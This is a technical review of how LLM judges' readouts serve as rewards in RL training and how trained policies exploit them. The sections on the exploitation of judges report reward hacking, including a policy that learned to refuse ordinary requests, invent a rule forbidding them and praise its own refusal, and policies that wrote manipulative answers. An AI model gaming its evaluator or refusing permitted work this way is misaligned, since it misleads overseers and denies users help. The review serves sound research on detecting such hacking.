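The probe on the smallest model beat both other readouts of the largest one. But the probe was the only readout that used GPT-4o's labels, and it learned from them how strict GPT-4o is. The main problem with the generated verdicts was that they were too lenient. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge accepted a criterion that GPT-4o had rejected in 33.7% of decisions, and rejected one that GPT-4o had accepted in only 4.2%. The probe's errors were more balanced, at 6.7% and 9.0%.

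General leniency matters less for a reward than for macro-F1. Xie and colleagues counted any token probability above 0.5 as "satisfied", but chose the probe's cut-off using labelled answers. In the ten-answer example, the inflated readout gave right answers 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. Its macro-F1 would be 0.38 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 1.00 with a cut-off of 0.9. GRPO uses the differences between scores and needs no cut-off, so the token probabilities might have been a better reward than 0.449 suggests. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy on them.

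The first two columns come closer to isolating the effect of the readout, because neither method used labels. Reading token probabilities instead of the written verdict raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's macro-F1 from 0.496 to 0.738. On PointRubric, a second dataset with more general questions, the same change raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's weighted accuracy from 51.8% to 76.6%. But the prompts also differ, since one has the judge answer 1 or 0 in a fixed format and the other has it answer "Yes" or "No". Xie and colleagues also treated verdicts that their program couldn't extract as invalid.

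A Qwen3 judge may also begin its reply with something other than a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found this on 12% to 49% of response pairs for three Qwen3 judges, but on under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. On these pairs, swapping the responses flipped 89.7% of the choices when they read the verdict from the first token, compared with 47.5% when they let the judge write its reply first. Reading the first token changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the problem.

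Finetuning gave the other readouts access to GPT-4o's labels too. Xie and colleagues trained each model to write GPT-4o's verdicts for a whole rubric, then repeated the tests with one criterion at a time. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with weighted accuracy for PointRubric and macro-F1 for the science questions:

| Readout | PointRubric, before → after | Science questions, before → after |
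|---|---|---|
| Generated verdict | 0.518 → 0.902 | 0.443 → 0.708 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.766 → 0.713 | 0.449 → 0.520 |
| Probe | 0.875 → 0.845 | 0.835 → 0.828 |

On PointRubric, the finetuned model's written verdicts were more accurate than any probe on a model of that size. On the science questions, finetuning closed about two thirds of the gap between the written verdict and the original probe. A large part of the probe's lead at this size therefore came from training on labels. The pattern did not hold for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose written verdicts gained only 0.033 on the science questions and fell from 0.888 to 0.846 on PointRubric.

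### More accurate probes, worse policies

Xie and colleagues then used the probes as rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, sampling four answers per question. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 held-out questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Reward judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Score of trained policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
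| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generated verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The paper's headline comparison is between the policy trained with the 1.7B probe, which scored 0.643, and the one trained with the 8B generated verdict, which scored 0.594. These rewards differ in both model and readout. With the 8B model for both readouts, the generated verdict led to the better policy, scoring 0.594 against 0.506 for the probe, even though the verdict had a much lower macro-F1. The intervals overlap in both comparisons, widely in the first, and they reflect only the choice of test questions because each reward had a single training run.

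Among the probes, the most accurate one trained the worst policy. The probes used as rewards were refitted versions with fewer labels, from 500 answers, so the macro-F1 scores in the table are only a guide to their accuracy. A possible explanation is saturation. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of answers from step 800 of three runs:

| Reward judge | Mean reward | Standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
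|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B generated verdict | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

By the end of training, the 8B probe hardly distinguished between answers. Rewards built from the written verdicts varied more, even though each verdict was only a 1 or a 0, because a weighted combination of six or more criteria can take many values. A measurement taken this late doesn't show whether saturation held the policy back or whether the policy had already learned to write answers that the probe scored near 1.

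The same figures suggest poor calibration on the policy's own answers. The 8B probe gave an average reward of 1.000 while GPT-4o gave the finished policy 0.506, a gap of about 0.49. The gap was about 0.27 for the 1.7B probe and 0.11 for the generated verdict. These gaps are rough because the rewards and the GPT-4o scores come from different questions, and the rewards come from only 32 answers per run. Even so, they show that a probe's accuracy on fixed answers may be a poor guide to its scores at the end of training.

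GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the policies, so its grades could favour the probe-trained policies over the one trained on generated verdicts. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the 1.7B-probe policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained one on 6. This gives some reassurance, but they did not compare the 1.7B-probe policy with the one trained on generated verdicts, so GPT-4o's scores are the only evidence on which of those two is better.

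### A decision head and a token-probability judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor compared a token-probability judge with a decision model, both built on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 backbone. The decision model accepts a question with up to 255 named options and uses a trained head to turn its last hidden state into a probability for each option. Both evaluators answered the same prompt about whether the final answer was correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor averaged each evaluator's probabilities over both option orders, then applied Platt scaling fitted on the same 1,024 labelled answers.

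The policy was Qwen3-1.7B. In each run, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 maths problems per step for 100 steps, or 25,600 answers in total. Only the reward differed between runs. One control based rewards on the answer key, and another gave random rewards of 0 or 1. The random control is necessary because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at maths even with random rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average answer length in tokens |
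|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 863 |
| Answer-token probability | 75.5% | 856 |
| Decision head | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The decision head beat the random reward by 4.0 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.1), so the reward caused most of the improvement. It matched the answer key, although the interval also allows a deficit of 1.8 points. It led the token-probability judge by 1.3 points, but the interval, −0.5 to 3.1, includes zero. Halfway through training, the token-probability policy was ahead, at 74.8% against 73.9%, although a second evaluation of the same decision-head checkpoint gave 74.85%. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore make no claim about which readout trains the better policy.

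The two policies did learn to behave differently. Training with the decision head made answers about 26% longer, almost exactly the same increase as with the answer key. The token-probability policy became more accurate while keeping its answers close to their original length.

The runs also provided the on-policy calibration measurement that earlier work lacked. The answer key supplied the correct labels but did not affect the rewards in either run.

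| Measure on the policy's answers | Decision head | Answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Only right answer in a group ranked first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

Each evaluator was measured on the policy it was training, so the two columns cover different answers. Still, the large difference in ECE is consistent with the small difference between the policies. ECE can't be lower than the gap between the average score and the overall accuracy. The token-probability judge's average reward stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's accuracy, which accounts for most of its ECE of 0.141. The decision head's average reward was also too low, by 0.04 to 0.06. GRPO removes any part of these errors that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so that part does not affect training.

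Part of the judge's error was that it undervalued right answers in particular. This narrowed the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, which weakened the update because Agnihotri and Kapoor did not divide by the standard deviation. In groups with one right answer, the decision head gave that answer 47% more of the total advantage.

The decision head's better ranking of right answers above wrong ones could help only in groups that contained both. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. A graded readout still gives different scores within those groups, but the differences can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The better ranking could therefore help in only roughly 1,400 of the 3,200 groups in each run.

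### Hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved at most three times in eight attempts. Here they combined the probability r that the final answer was correct with a second reading of the decision model. The model gave a probability for each step being the first error, and from these they calculated the expected share of the solution that came before any error:

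reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × (expected share of steps before the first error)

A solution with r = 0.2 and half its steps before the first error would get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40. This gives the policy something to learn from even when all eight answers are wrong.

After 50 steps, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 had risen from 72.2% to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the answer key. The 1.2-point difference between the two trained policies is again within the uncertainty. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to the decision model's overconfidence on such problems, described earlier. Right answers got an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, whereas the answer key's gap is 1.

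Overconfidence is probably only part of the explanation. The credit for correct steps also narrows the gap, because the factor (1 − r) gives more credit to answers with a low r. The decision model also missed many correct answers, giving only 65% of them a probability above one half. Adding the step credit to the answer key instead produced 75.7%, which was not clearly different from the result with the answer key alone.

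No training run on these hard problems used the token-probability judge, so the experiment shows where the decision model becomes weaker but not whether another readout would do better. All the runs used maths problems, one small policy and one random seed. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the decision model, though the company has published the weights.

### A scalar head on fixed answers

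Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared both readouts with an ordinary reward-model head, but only on fixed answers. The head belongs to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that assembled 26 million curated preference pairs. Each method received 100 labels for calibration. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Readout | PPE, one answer per question | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
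|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision head | 0.184 | 0.297 | 0.160 | 0.214 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.222 | 0.373 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Scalar head | 0.217 | 0.352 | 0.079 | 0.153 |

The decision head did best on the first two benchmarks, which mostly test correctness, and the scalar head did clearly better on the other two, which resemble its training data. The PPE result is a poor guide to the scalar head's value in GRPO. The test has one answer per question, so it compares scores across prompts, where the arbitrary constants in a head trained on comparisons do the most harm. In GRPO, these constants cancel. Before calibration, applying σ to the scalar head's scores gave an average of 0.90 when 47% of the answers were right. The scalar head also has a smaller backbone from a different family, so these results compare whole evaluators rather than readouts alone.

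### Written judgements and scalar heads as rewards

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, did train policies on scalar heads. They compared these with language models that reason in writing before they give a score, an approach they call RLLM. Every run trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same 3,000 maths problems, chosen because a program can't easily check the answers. The evaluators did not see reference answers. The results are average accuracies on five sets of competition problems:

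| Evaluator | Readout | Accuracy of policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.2% |
| Athene-RM-8B | Scalar head | 29.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar head | 36.0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar head | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Written score | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Written score | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Written score | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Written score | 43.4% |

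Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that judges that reason outperform scalar heads, but most of the evaluators they compare have different backbones. The best judge has four times as many parameters as the largest scalar model, and its training included 18,774 examples labelled by GPT-OSS-120B. The two most closely matched evaluators are both based on Llama-3.1-8B, and there the scalar head scored 36.0% and the written score 35.7%. Even these two differ in training, because only one used the 26 million preference pairs behind Skywork's models. The strong results for written scores all come from Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models, which are better at maths, so the experiment gives more evidence about the value of a capable evaluator that can reason than about the effect of the readout.

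The result for Qwen3-1.7B is harder to explain by size. The policy improved by 3.6 points with an evaluator no larger than itself, while scalar heads with 7 and 8 billion parameters added at most 0.9 points. Training a scalar head on Qwen3-1.7B would show how much of that difference comes from the written reasoning, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not include one.

Their other runs also show that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers is a poor predictor of its value for training. They trained three versions of a Qwen3-32B judge, each on answers from a different model, and each became more accurate on new answers from that model. But only the version trained on answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy itself, improved the final result, from 41.9% with the untrained judge to 43.4%. The versions trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B reached 41.1% and 40.4%.

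In a separate experiment, verifiers judged whether the policy's answer was equivalent to a reference answer they were given. A small trained verifier agreed with human labels on 83% of difficult cases, compared with 95% for GPT-OSS-120B. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy with the small verifier as the reward lowered its average score from 13.3% to 9.5%, while training with GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 31.8%.

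In one test, Aggarwal and colleagues kept the evaluator's weights fixed and obtained the reward in three ways: rating answers singly, comparing all pairs in both orders, or scoring answers in threes. Qwen3-1.7B, with no special training as a judge, evaluated its own groups of eight answers to open-ended chat prompts. On the hard prompts of ArenaHard, the untrained policy's win rate was 6.4%. Training with single ratings lowered it to 5.3%, while pairs raised it to 8.5% and threes to 10.1%. The 95% intervals for single ratings and pairs do not overlap, so how developers question a model can decide whether it is useful as a reward. On ArenaHard's creative writing prompts and on AlpacaEval, pairs did slightly better than threes. Both methods take more computation than single ratings, because a group of eight answers contains 28 pairs or 56 threes.

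### Labels, training and computation

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compares readouts of 50 frozen open-weight judges on eight sets of response pairs. Averaged over all judges and sets, accuracy was 57.7% for the plain verdict, 62.5% after averaging over both response orders, and 72.1% for a probe trained on the hidden states. Probes need labels, so a fair comparison must also consider what other methods could achieve with the same labels.

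The gain varied widely between benchmarks. On LLMBar, a benchmark built so that the more attractive response is the worse one, the order-averaged verdict was right 45.6% of the time and the probe 84.6%. But the shorter response in LLMBar is usually the better one, and a classifier that used only length reached about 80%. Unlike the untrained verdict, the probe could learn this pattern from its labels. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The hidden states therefore contain information that the verdicts miss. On JudgeBench, where length doesn't predict the right answer, the probe and the order-averaged verdict performed equally well.

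Labels can also be used to finetune the judge itself. With the same labels, a probe raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, while finetuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, raised it to 72.4%. In another test, on a 24-billion-parameter judge, a probe reached 75.3% and finetuning all the weights reached only 65.9%, although Mukherjee and Sitaram had not tuned the settings for that finetuning. Together with the PointRubric results, this suggests that finetuning a judge on the labels can help more than a new readout, but less reliably.

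Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage for probes when judges scored single answers against a rubric, which seems to contradict Xie and colleagues. The metrics may explain part of the difference. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured correlation with graded human scores, which can be high even when a judge is uniformly lenient, while macro-F1 penalises leniency heavily. The judges also differ, and Xie and colleagues found their largest gaps in models with under 2 billion parameters.

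Extra training is the main confound in the comparison between the decision head and token probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this by using 1,600 PPE labels to fit new heads to the hidden states of the original backbone and the decision model. The original backbone's Brier score fell from 0.217 with token probabilities to 0.198 with a new head. A new head on the decision model reached 0.177. So about half of the improvement came from reading the same backbone with a label-trained head, and the other half from changes inside the decision model. Some of the lower on-policy ECE may have the same origin.

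Extra computation explains less of the difference in results than the choice of readout does. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested six judges on four benchmarks and found that taking the majority of five votes raised accuracy only from 56.8% to 58.1%, while a probe fitted on 256 labels reached 68.2%. In the runs by Xie and colleagues, generating verdicts with an 8B model took 10.7 times as much judging time as using a 1.7B probe, mostly because the model was larger and had to generate text, but it did not train a clearly better policy.

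Few of the experiments train policies on different readouts of the same weights, and their results conflict. With the 8-billion-parameter rubric judge, training on generated verdicts worked better than training on a probe's output, although the difference could be due to chance. Mukherjee and Sitaram found the opposite when they used a judge's verdicts and a probe's predictions as labels for DPO. On LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy favoured the better response in 46.3% of new pairs after training on the verdicts, 78.7% after training on the probe's labels, and 82.5% after training on human labels. On the less misleading RewardBench 2, the probe's labels added only 1 to 3 points.

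The readout alone can therefore change what a policy learns, especially when a judge's verdicts follow a superficial feature or its scores saturate. These studies do not establish a general ranking of readouts. None of them trained policies on both a probe and a Platt-scaled token probability using the same frozen judge and the same labels. That comparison would separate the benefit of the hidden state from the benefit of the labels.

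## Which readouts can the policy exploit, and how?

Training makes the policy more likely to write answers that score above their group's average. Some of these answers are better than the rest, and others merely have scores that are too high. A score can be too high because of an evaluator error or a readout error. In an evaluator error, the evaluator misjudges the answer, for example because it overlooks a wrong sum, and the mistake affects every readout of that evaluator. In a readout error, the evaluator could have rejected the answer, but the procedure that produces the score doesn't use what the evaluator can work out.

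Suppose a solution to the counting problem ends with the wrong answer, 380, and the judge gives it a P(Yes) of 0.9. If the judge also gets 380 when it solves the problem on its own, the high score reflects an evaluator error, and switching to votes or stated confidence is unlikely to help. If the judge gets 400 on its own, the high score reflects a readout error.

A readout error helps the policy only if the policy can cause it by changing its answer. GRPO cancels the effect of a lenient prompt that raises every score equally. Option order mostly adds noise, because the policy can't choose whether its answer comes first. Sensitivity to an answer's tone is more dangerous, because a policy could learn to write in a persuasive tone. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), casually assertive objections persuaded models to change their answers 84.5% of the time, with changes both from wrong to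 right and from right to wrong.

Changing the judge's instructions helps some judges more than others. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges on wrong answers with persuasive explanations. An instruction to decide conservatively raised the rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B. The training toolkit in *AgentTune* (2026) picks a judge prompt at random for each call, so that the policy can't adapt to one wording. This can reduce the effect of an error specific to one prompt, but not of an error that all the prompts share.

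### Why the highest score contains the largest error

Best-of-n sampling shows how selection turns harmless random errors into a systematic one. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator adds an independent random error with the same distribution. Over all answers, the average error is zero. A program then keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with a given score in this situation:

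expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Both variances are 1 here, so half of the winner's score is quality and half is error. In the last column of the table, one answer in 200 is flawed, with a true quality of −2 but a score of 6, which ordinary answers almost never reach.

| n | Winner's average score | Quality | Error | Quality with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
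| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −0.89 |

With ordinary errors alone, selecting from more answers still improves quality, although the score increasingly exaggerates the improvement. With the rare flaw, quality peaks and then falls, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a flawed answer, which always gets the highest score. The sample contains a flawed answer 2% of the time at n = 4 and 72% of the time at n = 256. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because once the policy has earned a high reward for a flawed answer, it writes such answers more often.

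### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall for reward-model heads. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the large model's score, known as the gold reward.

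The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain and β the damage from overoptimisation. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β). The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy.

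More labels also help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that in a simplified model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting policy adds no true reward and risks overoptimisation. They trained heads on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold reward closely followed the predicted dependence on M. They tested the heads by selecting or reweighting fixed samples, without training a policy.

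### Outliers and saturation

A reward-model head's score has no upper limit, so one badly overrated answer can dominate an update. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, six ordinary ones score 2, a better one scores 3, and a worthless one scores 50. The table gives the advantages computed from the raw scores and from the same scores after the logistic function σ maps them to values between 0 and 1.

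| Reward | Ordinary answers | Better answer | Worthless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no division by the standard deviation | −6.1 | −5.1 | 41.9 |
| Raw score, with division | −0.39 | −0.32 | 2.65 |
| σ(score), no division | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| σ(score), with division | −0.56 | 1.11 | 2.22 |

Training on raw scores discourages the better answer almost as much as the ordinary ones. Using σ instead encourages the better answer, but encourages the worthless one more. A bounded readout limits how much reward an error can add, but it doesn't correct the ranking.

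Bounding the reward with σ makes it saturate. The slope of σ is 0.25 at a score of 0 but only 0.007 at a score of 5, so once most answers score that high, real improvements hardly change the reward and training tends to stall. A developer may not notice the stall if the reward has several parts. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's quality score with a test of whether the answer works, and proves that when every answer in a group gets the same quality score, the test alone determines their ranking.

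Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, looked for a transform that avoids both problems and used σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is again the score of a reference answer. New answers start near the steepest part of the curve, so learning is fast at first and then slows. They trained Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on σ(r − r_ref) won 70.8% of comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The policy trained on raw scores won 0.1%, and its answers had more than doubled in length.

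Shifting the curve towards high scores slowed learning at first and still led to hacking later. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average also failed completely, perhaps because the limits rise along with the scores. The benefit of σ was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic.

Answer-token probabilities are bounded, yet policies can exploit them well before training stalls. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on grade-school maths. The reward was a judge's P(Yes) after Platt scaling fitted to the starting policies' answers. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps:

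| Judge | AUROC at the start | Answers the judge accepts | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Calibration at the start didn't prevent any of this. Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were harder to exploit, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between initial AUROC and the eventual depth of hacking. The overrated answers were ordinary wrong solutions. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

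Training on true labels raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the 0.5-billion-parameter policy no clear gain. The judges therefore caused the declines in the table, but not necessarily the lack of improvement. They had at most 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning, so the results may not hold for stronger judges.

### What ensembles can and can't prevent

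*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with ensembles of five heads and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling, using the ensemble's minimum score or its mean minus a variance penalty eliminated overoptimisation. Using the plain mean still led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the two conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty (0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

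*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and found clearer limits. The researchers pretrained five copies of a T5 model from different random seeds, then finetuned each five times. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more once a policy trained against one of them. When an ensemble with different pretraining seeds chose the best of several summaries, its choices had a 90% win rate over the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that differed only in finetuning and 85.3% for a single model.

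The ensemble's members still shared some errors. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded general quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

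### Answers that become more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that language-model judges from different developers also share errors. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths questions and then judged its own answers without a reference solution. DPO trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The prompt suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training to reinforce. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the reward came from correct answers instead, the acceptance rate stayed about the same and accuracy rose by 3 points.

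Zhou then had other judges assess the answers. These are the shares of wrong answers they accepted after the first and second rounds:

| Judge | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Requiring unanimity during training didn't help either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges approved rose from 41% to 73%, and the share that Qwen3-14B accepted, though it had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

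Much of this was readout error. The 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers even when told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. With the same weights, it accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still in view. In a third version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and a program accepted the policy's answer only if it matched the judge's. When this version supplied the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy didn't improve.

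The remedy works only when a program can compare final answers and the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced overrating by an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The danger also depends on how often the policy errs, because the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate. When the policy reasoned in writing and got 84% of questions right, the acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 percentage points. Zhou also notes that debate, in which a second model can point out errors, works differently from a lone judge.

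### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before scoring might catch more of these errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions that have no answer key. Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated answers from 0 to 9, and they used its ratings both to train smaller Qwen3 judges and to evaluate the final policies.

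The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO to predict its scores. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained for up to 1,200 steps. Their reward was the probability-weighted mean rating for both types of judge, so the study compares judges, not readouts.

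Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, nor did a KL penalty or detailed rubrics written by the gold judge. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers did not predict the collapse. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9.

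With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The Llama-3.1-8B policy had raised its scores by learning to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 or so examples that Liu and colleagues inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt to target the trick, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

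The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, this policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and close to o3's 92.4%. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again with manipulative answers. Models of very different sizes share these evaluator errors, and the policy that found them was much smaller than the gold judge.

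Reasoning judges led to the same collapse as non-reasoning judges if they were trained without imitating the gold judge's reasoning or if their reasoning was very short. The small judges may therefore have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards by imitating its long reasoning, which would explain why the same answers fooled both.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

Research on deliberate attacks has shown that judges sometimes accept answers with no real content, but a policy can exploit such a flaw only if it happens to write such an answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions into one number, which they call exposure:

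exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose each step has 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 3% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 4.6. A pattern that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

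Lyu and colleagues finetuned a small Qwen policy to produce known patterns at chosen rates, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but that pattern also had the highest judge error rate in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a falsely accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage. After one pattern had taken over, the policy sometimes switched to another that fooled the judge more often. Without the finetuning, the patterns were too rare for the policy to exploit within 300 steps.

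### No comparison of all four readouts

No study has compared how exploitable all four readouts are when they come from the same evaluator. The classic overoptimisation curves come from reward-model heads, Wang used answer-token probabilities, Liu and colleagues used weighted mean ratings, and Zhou used accept-or-reject decisions. These studies also used different evaluators, tasks and training algorithms, so their results don't show which readouts are easier to exploit.

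How each number is produced suggests some differences that such a study could test. A head's scale is unlimited, so outliers should be its main weakness. Stated confidence comes in round numbers, so a small flourish may add nothing unless it moves the judge from 85 to 90, which adds the full 5 points. A trick that works on only one line of reasoning in eight should have little effect on vote frequency, because it raises the score by only 1/8. If the evaluator makes an error every time, the policy should be able to exploit it through any of the readouts.

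### How to detect hacking

The mean reward can't reveal hacking, because it rises whether or not the answers improve. To detect hacking, developers need labels for fresh answers from the current policy. In this invented example, people label 100 answers at each of three points in a run, and 40 are right each time.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance rate minus accuracy | Discrimination |
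|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary hacking | 38 of 40 | 51 of 60 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Hidden hacking | 20 of 40 | 40 of 60 | 0.20 | −0.17 |

Discrimination here is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, the measure Zhou used. In the second row, the problem shows up as a growing gap between acceptance and accuracy. In the third row, that gap hasn't changed, but the judge now accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and only discrimination shows this. A constant gap, like the decision head's slight underrating of answers in the previous section, is not a sign of hacking.

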